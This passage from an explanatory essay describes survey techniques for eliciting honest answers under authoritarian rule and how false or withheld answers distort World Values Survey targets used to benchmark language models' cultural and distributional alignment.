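When people do follow the rules, the method can work well. *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions* (Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro, 2016) compared survey estimates with the official result of a 2011 referendum on abortion in Mississippi. All the indirect methods came closer to the result than direct questions did, and randomised response and endorsement experiments had the least bias. But voters in Mississippi were hiding their votes from disapproving neighbours rather than from the police, and they had less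 reason to suspect the researchers than people under authoritarian rule do.

Randomised response estimates the share of the population that would answer yes, so it can provide a target for a yes-or-no item. It could in principle also cover a WVS question with four answers, if the die roll sometimes determined which of the four a respondent gave. With 2,000 respondents, random error would add less than 0.001 to Libovický's squared gap on a yes-or-no item, but the cheating in the example would add about 0.11.

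### Endorsement experiments

In an *endorsement experiment*, respondents rate a policy, and some of them hear that a particular person or group backs it. If the backer's name changes the average rating, the difference measures how people feel about the backer.

In *Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime*, Lyall, Imai and Blair (2011) used this method in Afghanistan, where asking a man directly whether he supported the Taliban could endanger him and the interviewer. They surveyed 2,754 men in 204 villages in five mostly Pashtun provinces in early 2011. An average of three people besides the interviewer were present at each session, and the survey firm had to negotiate access with village elders, militia commanders and Taliban leaders.

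The men heard a proposal to overhaul the Afghan prison system, with new prisons in every district and new programmes for inmates. About a third, chosen at random, were told only that the proposal was recent, while the others were told it came from either the Taliban or "foreign forces", meaning the NATO-led coalition. All rated it on a five-point scale from strong agreement to strong disagreement. The survey did the same with proposals on district elections, the election commission and corruption.

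This protects respondents because there are many reasons to dislike a prison reform. A man who rates the Taliban's proposal poorly can say he objects to the cost.

Suitable policies are hard to find. The researchers wanted proposals on related subjects so that they could combine the answers. People had to know the issues already, because otherwise they might learn something about the policy from the backer's name. Opinion also had to be divided, since a name can't raise the rating of a policy that everyone already strongly supports. And both sides had to have actually backed each proposal, which Lyall and colleagues call "no mean feat" for two sides at war.

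In Helmand, a Taliban stronghold, people rated proposals much higher when they came from the Taliban than when they came from the coalition. In Kunar, naming the coalition raised support for at least two of the proposals. Men harmed by the coalition supported it less and the Taliban more, but men harmed by the Taliban did not support the coalition more. On average only 4.5% answered "don't know", and refusals were rare except in one district of Helmand where a military operation was under way. Lyall, Blair and Imai (2013) later published the study in the *American Political Science Review*.

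These results don't show what percentage of Afghans supported the Taliban. Suppose a policy averages 3.4 out of 5 without a backer and 3.1 with one. The 0.3 drop could occur because everyone slightly dislikes the backer, or because 15% of people hate the backer and lower their rating by two points while the other 85% don't care. The researchers combined the four proposals in a statistical model that estimates support for each side, but that estimate is also a position on a relative scale, useful for comparing villages or combatants with each other.

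An endorsement experiment therefore can't replace the answer to a WVS question such as how much confidence people have in their government, but it could serve as a different kind of target. A researcher could give a language model the same proposals with and without the backer's name and check whether its ratings shift as much as people's did.

This method may not work in a one-party state. In Afghanistan two rivals were competing for support, but in China most serious proposals come from the government, so respondents may assume that it backs a policy even when the survey doesn't say so. Naming the government would then barely change their ratings, whatever they thought of the government. And if the government has publicly adopted the policy, a low rating is open criticism, which the method was meant to let respondents avoid.

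### Implicit association tests

An *implicit association test* measures how quickly people pair one idea with another. In theory, people reveal automatic attitudes when they have no time to censor themselves.

Huang, Intawan and Nicholson, in *In Government We Trust*, gave a test of this kind to Chinese internet users between April and June 2018. Words appeared on a screen, and respondents sorted them as fast as they could by pressing one of two keys. In one round the word "government" shared a key with words such as "reliable" and "honest". In the other it shared a key with "unreliable" and "dishonest". Each person's score is

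D = (average time when paired with distrust − average time when paired with trust) / standard deviation of the times.

Someone who takes 0.70 seconds with the trust words and 0.78 seconds with the distrust words scores 0.32 if the standard deviation is 0.25 seconds. Scores run from −2 to 2, and a positive score counts as implicit trust. Of the 1,543 people whose results the researchers kept, 83.7% had positive scores, and the average score was 0.29.

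The scores were unrelated to people's direct answers, with a correlation of −0.0015. Most respondents who openly said they distrusted the government also had positive scores. Huang and colleagues argue that most Chinese people trust their government both in their stated answers and on the test, and that this, together with earlier research, makes the high trust in Chinese surveys look largely genuine. They don't argue that the test proves the stated answers honest.

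But the same researchers report a very similar pattern in the United States, where most people also had positive scores and the scores were again unrelated to stated trust. Americans who tell a pollster that they distrust their government are presumably not hiding support for it. The test may measure something vaguer than political support, such as what people learned about government at school. In China, more educated people had higher implicit trust but lower stated trust, which fits this explanation.

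Huang and colleagues also checked whether the scores predicted other attitudes. On a scale of 0 to 100, people with the highest implicit trust were 19 points more confident than people with the lowest that the government could handle a foreign attack. However, the researchers measured this confidence with direct questions, so the check relies on the kind of answer that the implicit test was meant to avoid.

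The political scientists who ran the 2020 list experiments in China raise a more basic objection. Someone who has spent a lifetime avoiding trouble may quickly pair "government" with good words out of habitual caution rather than support. Respondents who think the state monitors their computers may also try hard to get the "right" pairing, because the test gives them no anonymity.

Results from Egypt count somewhat against this objection. *Implicit Attitudes toward an Authoritarian Regime* reports that about 58% of Egyptian respondents had positive implicit attitudes towards President Abdel Fattah el-Sisi. If the test mainly recorded caution, the figure should probably have been higher. Some groups were more likely to praise him openly while having neutral or negative implicit scores, as expected if they were falsifying their opinions. The link between implicit scores and openly stated opinions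 was weaker than in studies of democratic leaders, which also suggests falsification. But a weak link alone doesn't prove falsification, since there was no link in the American study of trust in government.

Unlike list experiments and randomised response, the test gives each individual a score. But no formula converts a score of 0.29 into a share of people with "a great deal" of confidence in the government. The 83.7% figure depends on counting everyone who scores above zero as trusting. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, moving the cut-off to 0.15 would lower the figure to about two thirds. It would be a mistake to use either percentage as a target.

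### What refusals reveal

The WVS already contains another possible sign of fear, because it records who answers "don't know" or gives no answer. Survey researchers call this *item non-response*. Two political scientists used it to build an index of self-censorship that needs no new interviews:

index = average non-response on questions about the regime − average non-response on harmless questions.

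The regime questions were about confidence in the government, human rights and how democratic the country is. The harmless ones were about trust in other people, satisfaction with life and confidence in television. If 12% of people skipped the regime questions and 3% skipped the harmless ones, the index would be 0.09.

The average was 0.022 in authoritarian countries and 0.014 in full democracies, a difference of less than one percentage point. Most authoritarian countries, including Singapore, Thailand and Zimbabwe, scored much like democracies. China was the main exception, with some of the highest scores in its surveys of 2001, 2007 and 2012. Morocco, Egypt in 2001 and Jordan in 2007 also scored high. Scores were about two to four points lower where the ruler faced elections, but they were not reliably higher where repression was worse.

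The two researchers took this as a reason to doubt that people under authoritarian rule widely pretend to support their governments. They argued that if the questions were frightening, more people would refuse to answer them. They also noted that the WVS has no samples from some of the harshest regimes, such as North Korea.

Some people say "don't know" because they don't know, not because they are afraid. Subtracting the "don't know" answers to harmless questions should correct for this, but only if those questions are as difficult as the sensitive ones, and it is probably easier to say whether you are satisfied with your life than how democratic your country is. The researchers tried other sets of questions, including one with twenty harmless items, and their main results barely changed.

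Non-response also depends on the interviewers. *Re-evaluating Political Trust* (2020), which analysed a 2012 survey of more than 800 Chinese villagers and four other Chinese surveys, found low non-response to sensitive questions in all of them. Careful questionnaire design and interviewer training reduced it significantly. A high score may therefore partly reflect hurried fieldwork. Huang and colleagues also describe an experiment by Lei and Lu (2017) in which some Chinese respondents were told that the Communist Party had sponsored the survey. They were not significantly more likely to leave questions unanswered, and they didn't report more trust in the political system. This suggests fear plays a small role, unless the other respondents had already assumed that the Party was involved.

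A low score is even harder to interpret, because refusing to answer can be dangerous too. If all loyal citizens say they have confidence in the government, someone who says "don't know" stands out. A critic may therefore refuse to answer when moderately afraid but praise the government when more afraid.

A later simulation shows how this would affect the index. It gave 2,000 imaginary countries identical populations and varied only the penalty for disagreeing with the government. Each person's answer was a weighted average of her real opinion and the one the government wanted, on a scale from 1 (most critical) to 5 (most supportive), with "don't know" at 3. If fear gives the government's preferred answer half the weight, a critic whose real opinion is 1 says "don't know", since 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3. If fear gives it three quarters of the weight, she answers 4 and appears to be a supporter.

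As repression increased, the index therefore rose and then fell. Three of the imaginary countries (a democracy, a mild autocracy and a harsh autocracy) each scored 0.042. In the harsh autocracy, about 42% of people privately held critical opinions, but nobody expressed one.

The simulation assumes that silence is safer than criticism but riskier than praise, so it can't show how often this happens in real life. Some real surveys do fit. In Uzbekistan, fewer than 3% of WVS respondents said they lacked confidence in the government, and fewer than 2% left the question unanswered. In Pakistan in 2001, the index was high, yet more than half of respondents openly said they had little or no confidence in the government. Across all WVS surveys, people expressed more confidence in their governments where speech was less free, while the index had no consistent relation to confidence. Propaganda could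 also explain part of that pattern if it makes people sincerely like their governments.

Non-response therefore gives only a rate for a question or a country, which doesn't show what people think and so can't serve as a target. A high rate is still a good reason to distrust the average of those who did answer, and it can be used to calculate bounds on true support. The index researchers estimate that roughly 10% of Chinese citizens don't feel comfortable revealing their attitudes about the regime in surveys. If these people all refuse to answer and 90% of the rest express support, true support is between 81% (if every refuser is an opponent) and 91% (if every refuser is a supporter), provided that everyone else is honest. The 2020 list experiments put support for Xi Jinping well below 81%. If they are even roughly right, many of his opponents answer the question and say they support him.

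## Matching the full spread of answers instead of the average

A *distributional target* uses existing survey answers and records the share of people who chose each option, such as 10% "strongly disagree", 10% "disagree", 50% "agree" and 30% "strongly agree". With the options numbered from 1 to 4, the national mean would be 3.0, which hides the disagreement that the full distribution shows. But unlike indirect questions, which try to make answers more honest, a distributional target takes every answer at face value.

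### Measuring the distance between two distributions

If half the people in a country strongly disagree with a statement and half strongly agree, their mean answer on a four-point scale is 2.5. The mean is also 2.5 in a country where half mildly disagree and half mildly agree. A language model that matched the first country's average would therefore match the second's equally well.

The *Wasserstein distance*, also called the earth mover's distance, tells these countries apart. It treats each distribution as piles of earth and measures the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the share moved times the number of steps. On a scale with K ordered options,

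W(P, Q) = |F_P(1) − F_Q(1)| + … + |F_P(K − 1) − F_Q(K − 1)|,

where F(k) is the share of people who chose option k or a lower one. To turn the first country into the second, half the people move one step up and half move one step down, so W = 1. Researchers usually divide by K − 1, the largest possible distance, which gives 0.33 here.

The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* compares both distributions with their midpoint. If p and q are the two shares choosing option i, and m = (p + q)/2, then

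JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m),

summed over all options. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no option in common, so the two countries score 1. Some studies use its square root.

Jensen–Shannon does not account for the order of the options. If everyone in one country strongly agrees and everyone in another merely agrees, it gives 1, the same as if everyone in the second country strongly disagreed. Wasserstein counts the steps between options, so it gives 1 in the first case and 3 in the second. Czolgowski and Iyasele chose Wasserstein for this reason. Jensen–Shannon is more suitable for options without an order, such as a choice between national goals, because there are no meaningful steps to count.

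In *Mind the Gap*, Shankar, S P and colleagues (2026) compared five language models with Pew surveys from 12 Asian countries and territories, including Vietnam and Cambodia, using Jensen–Shannon as a main measure. They built each human distribution by adding up respondents' answers with Pew's survey weights. The models generally matched opinion on broad social issues but misrepresented religious views, especially those of minorities.

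### What false answers do to a distribution

For a yes-or-no question, one number f was enough to describe misreporting. With more options we need a table. Let f(i, j) be the probability that someone whose real answer is i tells the interviewer j. If t(i) is the true share holding opinion i, the reported share for answer j is

r(j) = Σ t(i) f(i, j), summed over all real answers i.

Suppose a survey statement praises the government. In truth, 20% of respondents strongly disagree, 20% disagree, 30% agree and 30% strongly agree. Half of each disagreeing group says "agree" out of fear, and everyone else answers honestly.

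| Real answer | True share | Says 1 | Says 2 | Says 3 | Says 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, strongly disagree | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2, disagree | 0.20 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3, agree | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4, strongly agree | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Reported share | | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The mean rises from 2.7 to 3.0, an error of 0.3. The Wasserstein distance between the true and reported shares is |0.20 − 0.10| + |0.40 − 0.20| + |0.70 − 0.70|, also 0.3, so switching from the average to the full distribution has not reduced the error.

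This happens whenever everyone who misreports moves in the same direction. The mean of a scale from 1 to K equals K minus the sum of F(1) to F(K − 1). The change in the mean is therefore the sum of the differences between the true and reported values of F, while the Wasserstein distance is the sum of the absolute values of those differences. If people only move up, no difference is negative, so the two sums are equal. A person who moves two steps up adds two steps to both measures, and nobody moves down to cancel this out.

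The measures differ when people misreport in both directions. Suppose half of the people with strong opinions at each end give the milder answer on the same side instead. The reported shares are then 0.10, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.15. The mean falls by only 0.05, but the Wasserstein distance is 0.25. A researcher who has only the reported shares would still not know that anyone had misreported.

A distributional target adds nothing for a yes-or-no question. If 90% said yes, then 10% said no, and the Wasserstein distance between two such distributions is the difference between their "yes" shares.

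Jensen–Shannon can fail to reflect how far people's answers have moved. In the main example it is 0.043. If the frightened people had said "strongly agree" instead of "agree", the mean would have risen to 3.2 and the Wasserstein distance to 0.5, but Jensen–Shannon would still be 0.043.

The example may exaggerate the problem, because researchers disagree about how many people misreport. The error is proportional to the share of dissenters who misreport, so it would be 0.06 if one in ten misreported instead of half.

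### Why one list experiment cannot repair the target

A researcher who knew the misreporting table could reverse it. In the example, doubling the two disagreeing shares raises each to 0.20, and subtracting the added 0.20 from "agree" restores the true distribution. Randomised response works this way because a die or spinner sets the table's probabilities, so the researcher knows them. When fear causes the misreporting, nobody knows the probabilities, and the survey can't supply them. A table for four options has 12 independent unknowns, since each row must add up to 1, and the survey provides only three independent shares.

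A list experiment adds one number to the direct answers, the total share of people who really agree with the statement, whether mildly or strongly. Suppose a perfect one puts that share at 60%, while 80% say they agree when asked directly. Then a fifth of respondents said they agreed but actually disagree. We still don't know how strongly they disagree, or whether they said they agreed mildly or strongly.

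If the respondents who hid their disagreement all strongly disagree and said "strongly agree", the true shares, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", are 0.30, 0.10, 0.50 and 0.10, with a mean of 2.4. If they all mildly disagree and said "agree", the shares are 0.10, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.30, with a mean of 2.8. Both distributions fit the survey and the list. The Wasserstein distance between them is 0.4, more than the 0.3 error the researcher wanted to correct.

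In theory, more lists could recover the whole distribution without a misreporting table. For a question with four options, one list would estimate the share who strongly agree, another the share who agree or strongly agree, and a third the share who give any answer except strongly disagree. In practice, with 2,000 respondents per list and the typical standard error of 4.1 points, chance alone would produce a Wasserstein error of about 0.10. If all three lists came out 22 points too low, as the Russian list for Fidel Castro did in 2021, the error would be 0.66, more than twice the error caused by fear. A WVS question with ten options would need nine lists.

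### Admitted dissent and refusals

A distributional target does keep the dissent that people were willing to admit. In the example, 20% of respondents say they disagree, which is half of those who really do. A model that always answered "agree" would match the reported mean of 3.0, but its normalised Wasserstein distance from the reported distribution would be 0.20, so it would lose points for leaving the dissenters out.

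Matching the full spread of answers can also keep refusals. Most evaluations drop them, including the one by Wedgwood and colleagues, who calculate shares only among people who gave a substantive answer. This treats people who refuse as if they held the same views as those who answer. If 10% of people refuse in the example and the rest answer as before, dropping the refusals in effect counts 80% of those who refused as agreeing with the government.

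Jensen–Shannon can include "refused" as one more category because it doesn't need the answers to be in order. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) does this with American survey questions and averages the result with a Wasserstein distance, which accounts for order. Wasserstein alone can't handle refusals unless the researcher decides where on the scale they belong, which means guessing what the people who refused think.

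Models also refuse to answer, but for different reasons than people do. When Wedgwood and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to predict people's answers, it gave a usable reply only 79% of the time, and most of its refusals were in Arabic. If a benchmark rewarded models for matching human refusals, a model trained to avoid controversy could be mistaken for one that accurately represents a population afraid to talk.

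### How closely models match the WVS

Wedgwood and colleagues put their 101 questions to each of the four models in four ways for 13 combinations of language and country, such as Arabic in Egypt. They either only translated the question, said that the user came from the country, told the model to answer as if it came from there, or asked it to predict how someone from there would answer. This produced 101 × 13 × 4 × 4 = 21,008 responses.

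For each response, they measured the distance to the human distribution, using normalised Wasserstein distance for ordered options and half the sum of the absolute differences in shares for unordered ones. The table gives the average improvement over the model's answer to the plain English question. Negative numbers mean the model moved away from the survey.

| Model | Translation only | User's country given | Answer as a local | Predict a local's answer |
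|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

GPT-5.4's average distance from the survey fell only from 0.343 to 0.270 when it predicted answers. Part of this distance is unavoidable because the models gave one answer per question, which can't match a spread of opinion. In the worked example, the best single answer is "agree", which is 0.20 away from the reported distribution but 0.30 away from the true one. Fear makes a one-answer model look more accurate because it pushes people towards the same option.

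GPT-5.4 also failed to predict how much Chinese respondents say they trust their institutions, which is far more than the world average. If many of those answers are insincere, the model's prediction may have been closer to private opinion than the survey results were. But its task was to predict people's answers, so the prediction was still wrong.

Building a model in a country doesn't seem to ensure that it matches people there better. On Russian questions, the Russian model YandexGPT-5-Lite improved by only 0.010 when asked to predict answers, while GPT-5.4 improved by 0.081. Czolgowski and Iyasele found a normalised distance of 0.436 between the small Chinese model Qwen3-4B and Chinese respondents, a worse match than American or Polish models had with any of the three countries tested.

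Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, compared full distributions on both sides. They asked eight models to write out the percentage of people who would choose each option on 144 WVS questions, and compared these with the answers from 66 countries and regions. Their score is the average over all questions of

1 − W/(K − 1),

so 1 is a perfect match. GPT-5 did best, with an average of 0.862 across countries. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 for the United States, but 0.788 for Myanmar and 0.786 for Egypt. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models saw too little material from such countries in training.

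False survey answers are unlikely to be the main reason for the low scores. Wasserstein distances obey the triangle inequality, so misreporting can't change a model's distance from the target by more than the distance between the true and reported distributions. In the worked example, that limit is 0.10 after normalising. If 20 of the 144 Egyptian distributions were distorted by that much, Egypt's score would change by at most 0.014, far less than the 0.11 gap between Egypt and the United States. On a benchmark made up only of political questions, the same misreporting could explain most of such a gap.

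Prompting helped considerably. For China, GPT-5 scored 0.835 in English and 0.860 in Chinese. It reached 0.904 when the Chinese prompt also included an instruction to answer as a Chinese person and five real answer distributions from the Chinese survey. GPT-5 may have inferred from these examples what Chinese people think, or only how they answer the WVS.

In the basic prompt, printed in a longer 2025 version of the study, Liu and colleagues tell models to rely on their understanding of "how humans may respond". An accurate model should therefore predict false answers as well as sincere ones. A high score is good evidence that a model can forecast a survey, but weaker evidence that it represents respondents' values correctly or is aligned with them.

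The choice between Jensen–Shannon and Wasserstein distance seems to matter less than the choice between a mean and a full distribution. In the 2025 version, country scores based on the two distances were highly correlated. Libovický compared his score based on means with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a relative of Jensen–Shannon that uses full distributions. The correlation between these two measures was only 0.47 across his set-ups, and 0.28 for LLaMA 3. A model can therefore score well on averages while matching the full distribution poorly.

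### Training models towards a distribution

Developers can make models match survey distributions better with fairly little data. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) corrects models' output without changing the models. It uses a regression to predict the share of people who chose an option from the share the model gave it, then rescales the predictions to add up to 100%. Across 15 models and three surveys, including the WVS, this improved the match by 16.3% on average. Between one and ten human distributions could be enough to fit the regression, although the match got worse for some social groups.

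Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a small Llama model on American opinion surveys, using a loss that is lowest when the model's probability for each answer equals the share of people who chose it. On questions the model had not seen in training, the average Wasserstein distance between its answer distribution and the human one fell from 0.22 to 0.13. The model also scored lower on a standard multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

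Both methods reproduce false answers along with sincere ones. In the worked example, half of the real dissent would be missing.

Leaving sensitive items out of the training data may not be enough to prevent this. When Jo trained the model on one topic at a time, it also matched the spread of answers better on nearly all the other topics, and training on politics particularly helped with questions about trust in institutions. If the answers about politics are false, training on them could distort a model's answers about trust, even if it never saw a question about trust. Jo used American data and a very small model, so it is unclear how far this would happen with a larger model and data from an authoritarian country.

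### How answers go together

A model can match the distribution of answers to every question and still combine those answers in ways that no real person does. Suppose half of a country's people are religious, and half of its people want strict limits on divorce. The two groups may be mostly the same people or mostly different people, and two separate distributions can't show which.

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely two models matched the spread of human answers to 193 World Values Survey questions. It covered ten groups, including women, conservatives and people from the Middle East. One model, OpinionGPT, was fine-tuned on Reddit posts by members of each group. The other was a general model told to answer as a member of the group. Each model gave 500 answers per question. OpinionGPT was closer to the human distributions for eight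 of the ten groups.

Williams and colleagues then took the questions with ordered answers and calculated how strongly the groups' average answers to each pair of questions rose and fell together. They did this for people and for each model, then correlated each model's results with the human ones. The correlation was 0.090 for OpinionGPT and 0.158 for the general model, so OpinionGPT did worse here, although it had done better question by question. Two random halves of the human data had a correlation of 0.999, so survey noise can't explain the poor results.

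Libovický found the same kind of reversal using individual respondents and repeated model runs. He tabulated the correlations between questions for each human population and model, then measured the distance between tables. Human populations were 0.64 to 0.95 apart, with China and Iran the closest pair. Mistral was 1.62 from Americans in the set-up that came closest to their average answers. Its answers to different questions were more consistent with one another than people's are.

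Models also tend to make simulated people too similar to one another. In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026) gave models descriptions of 3,268 adults in Chile, France and Brazil and the same choices between policies that those adults had faced. They then placed the real and simulated people on a map according to their choices. In the main comparisons, the variance among simulated people was only 0.4% to 10.5% of the variance among real people. Labelling the ends of the left–right scale in one model's prompt made its political divisions more realistic, but its simulated people stayed bunched together.

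False answers can hide this fault, because fear makes people's answers more alike. In the worked example, the variance of the answers falls from 1.21 to 0.80 when dissenters misreport. A model that understates disagreement will therefore look more accurate than it is when compared with the reported answers.

Fear can also create correlations between answers to different questions. Suppose people privately split evenly on each of two political questions, and their opinions on the two are unrelated. If a third of the population is frightened and says yes to both, the answers will have a correlation of 0.25. A benchmark that rewards models for reproducing such correlations would then count this fear as part of the country's values.

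## Separate targets for regions and social groups

A full distribution of answers shows that people in a country disagree, but not who disagrees with whom. If 30% of respondents reject a statement, they may live all over the country or mostly in one province. Researchers can find out by splitting the sample by region, religion, ethnic group or generation, and can then build a separate target for each group. This could let a model represent a minority's views without averaging them with the majority's.

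### How much opinion varies within countries

*People Are Not Just Their Countries* compared differences between countries with differences between social groups. The researchers gave ten models questions that 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel had answered, and scored how close each person's answers were to each model's. Country of residence explained between 7.3% and 27.8% of the variation in these scores, depending on the model. Fifteen social traits together, including education, income and religion, explained about as much. Country and traits combined explained 28% to 43%, so each explains some variation that the other does not.

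Differences in social makeup, such as the share of graduates or Muslims, explained little of the gaps between countries. The gaps barely shrank when the researchers reweighted each country's sample to have the same social mix. The largest, between Sweden and Bulgaria, was 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.05 between Protestants and Muslims. But for most of the models, country mattered much less on a set of questions about abstract personal values, such as how much someone identifies with a person who values tradition. It mattered more when the questions also covered political and social issues, which people living under authoritarian rule have most reason to fear being asked about.

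These scores measure how far each person is from a model, not how far people are from each other, so two people with opposite opinions can get the same score. Most of the countries are also democracies.

There is less evidence from authoritarian states. The 1990–93 World Values Survey included China and Nigeria. In most of the countries where its data identified ethnic groups, those groups differed significantly in their support for democratic values, often by more than countries differed from each other. Some of any such variation is noise from people who misread questions or answer carelessly, while fear reduces variation on sensitive questions.

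Singapore, which political scientists often class as a mild autocracy, provides a more recent example. In *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) split its 2,012 WVS respondents into 98 overlapping groups by sex, age, ethnicity or religion, or by two of these at once. They used each group's most common answer as its target. All the groups they compared had the same most common answer on 49 of 214 questions. Asked whether taxing the rich to help the poor is essential to democracy, people aged 25 to 34 most often chose 5 out of 10, and people over 65 chose 10.

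The groups disagreed most about religion and least about trust and social ties, a category that includes the WVS questions on confidence in the government, the police and the courts. Singaporeans of all backgrounds may trust their institutions to a similar degree, or they may be similarly careful about what they tell interviewers.

Tan and colleagues also trained several small models on some of the groups and tested them on combinations that were not in the training data, such as an age group within a religion. Accuracy rose by an average of 17.4%, but training widened the gaps between the best-served and worst-served groups when the researchers took into account how far off the wrong answers were. Higher average accuracy can therefore leave minorities further behind. Even before training, models were better at imitating people who were young, male, Chinese or Christian.

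### Forty people in a region

Dividing a sample can quickly leave very few people in each group. Tan and colleagues required at least 30 respondents per group, but at 30 the margin of error for a percentage is up to 18 points. Suppose 40% of a group really prefers one answer and 30% another. With 30 respondents, the less popular answer has roughly a one in four chance of coming out ahead. Tan and colleagues found that the most common answer's lead did not shrink in smaller groups, and took this as a sign that sample size had not distorted their targets. But a ten-point lead among 30 respondents is much weaker evidence of what the whole group prefers than the same lead among 1,000.

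National surveys are rarely designed to provide regional targets. The World Values Survey's *Myanmar Technical Details* describe a plan for 1,200 interviews in early 2020, with 192 in Yangon but only 48 in Mon State, 36 in Kayin State and 24 in the capital, Nay Pyi Taw. The 36 people in Kayin were to come from three places, 12 from each. Neighbours tend to give similar answers, so they add less information than people chosen independently. If the correlation between neighbours' answers is 0.05, the variance of the regional average is 1 + 11 × 0.05 = 1.55 times as large as it would be with independent selection, and the 36 people provide about as much information as 23 chosen independently.

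The usual remedy is *multilevel regression with poststratification*. A statistical model predicts each person's answer from their region and from traits such as age, sex and education. It estimates all regions together, so data from other regions inform the estimate for a region with few respondents. Researchers then average the predictions for each region, weighting each type of person by their share of the region's population in the census.

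In simplified form, the first step gives

estimate = w × (the region's own average) + (1 − w) × (the prediction from similar people elsewhere),

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n).

Here n is the number of respondents in the region, σ² is the variance of individual answers, and τ is how far regions typically are from their predictions.

Suppose 20 of a region's 40 respondents agree with a statement, so its own average is 50%, with a margin of error of about 15 points. Among people of the same age, sex and education elsewhere, 70% agree, and regions usually differ from predictions made this way by about 5 points. For a yes-or-no question split evenly, σ² is 0.25, so w = 0.0025/(0.0025 + 0.00625) = 0.29. The estimate is 0.29 × 50 + 0.71 × 70, or about 64%, with a margin of error of about 8 points. With 400 respondents, w would be 0.8 and the estimate 54%.

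The second step corrects for the makeup of the sample. Suppose the model estimates agreement in this region at 55% among people under 35 and 70% among older people. If the census shows that 40% of adults there are under 35, the regional estimate is 0.4 × 55% + 0.6 × 70% = 64%. This estimate would be the same if 30 of the 40 respondents had been young.

This method works well when regions differ for reasons the model accounts for, but badly when a region is unusual in other ways. If true agreement in the example is 50%, the figure from the 40 respondents was correct and the model moved the estimate 14 points away from it. A region whose people have suffered a crackdown is likely to be unusual in this way. Fear may also have led people in other regions to give false answers, which the model then uses in its estimate.

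### When some groups hide more than others

The 2020 list experiments in China, which found much lower support for Xi Jinping than direct questions did, suggest that bias can differ enough between groups to reverse the order of their targets rather than shift them all equally. When asked directly, respondents from China's Han majority were less likely than ethnic minority respondents to say they supported Xi. In the list experiments, they were about 20 points more likely to support him. They were also about 15 points more likely in June to think that the government works for the people, and about 20 points more likely in November to think that China's system of government is best.

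The earlier formula for reported support, r = t + f(1 − t), shows how such a reversal can happen. The figures here are illustrative.

| Group | True support (t) | Opponents who claim support (f) | Reported support (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han | 70% | 80% | 94% |
| Minorities | 50% | 92% | 96% |

Suppose 30% of the Han and 50% of minorities dissent, but only 20% of Han dissenters and 8% of minority dissenters admit it. Stated dissent is then 6% among the Han (30% × 20%) and 4% among minorities (50% × 8%). A developer who trained a model on these direct answers would wrongly teach it that minorities support the government more than the Han do.

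The size of the real gap is uncertain. If minorities made up about 9% of each wave, close to their share of the population, there were only about 180 among 2,000 respondents. The variance formula of Blair and colleagues would then give a margin of error of about 20 points for the difference between the groups with typical lists, even after pooling both waves, or about 15 points if the harmless items offset each other well, as the researchers intended. The result is therefore compatible with a true gap of 5 or 35 points. Minority respondents would also look less supportive if they miscounted more often, for instance because they were reading in a second language.

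Education shows a similar pattern. Graduates and people who left after early middle school gave about the same answers when asked directly, but graduates were 10 to 20 points more supportive in the list experiment. In November, the difference was statistically significant on only three of five measures. The results imply that less educated people were hiding more opposition.

Other Chinese research suggests the opposite. *The shadow of social desirability bias* (Li, Lü and colleagues, 2026) reviewed two studies of refusals to answer and two of false answers. One study of false answers found more of them among educated people, while the other found them among people with and without degrees. Results for age and Communist Party membership also conflicted. The clearest pattern was that people with more education, higher incomes or urban registration were less likely to refuse a sensitive question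 but more likely to answer it falsely. Li and colleagues suggest that some people of lower status refuse because they don't understand terms such as "human rights", or find it too much effort to work out a false answer.

This matters because most benchmarks, including the Singaporean one, drop refusals. Suppose 60% of rich city residents and 60% of poor villagers support the government. In the city everyone answers, but half of the opponents lie, so reported support is 80%. In the village nobody lies, but half of the opponents refuse to answer, so support among those who answer is 60/80 = 75%. The two groups have identical opinions but different targets. The villagers' refusals at least show that true support could be anywhere from 60% to 80%, while the city's data look complete even though they overstate support by 20 points, compared with 15 in the village.

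Li and colleagues also present evidence that falsification may not vary much between groups. They compared a direct question about trust in county officials, which 14,368 people answered in 2014, with a list experiment on 12,156 people in the same 74 prefectures in 2015. Trust was 37.8% when people were asked directly and 23.4% in the list experiment. The gap was similar in most groups, and only the poorest fifth did not overstate their trust. If this pattern holds more widely, direct answers would still rank most groups correctly.

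However, the size of the gap depends on the researchers' decision to count answers of 6 or more on the direct question's 0-to-10 scale as trust. Ethnicity is also not among the five characteristics in their review of earlier research, so their findings don't contradict the result for Han and minority respondents.

They mainly wanted to know whether people who receive welfare benefits trust officials more. When asked directly, people with state health insurance or a pension reported more trust. In the list experiment, the link disappeared for pensions and turned negative for health insurance, though the negative result could be due to chance (p = 0.127). People with higher household incomes showed less trust in the list experiment, and that result was statistically significant. Li and colleagues found similar disagreements between direct questions and list experiments in data from Sri Lanka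 and Guatemala.

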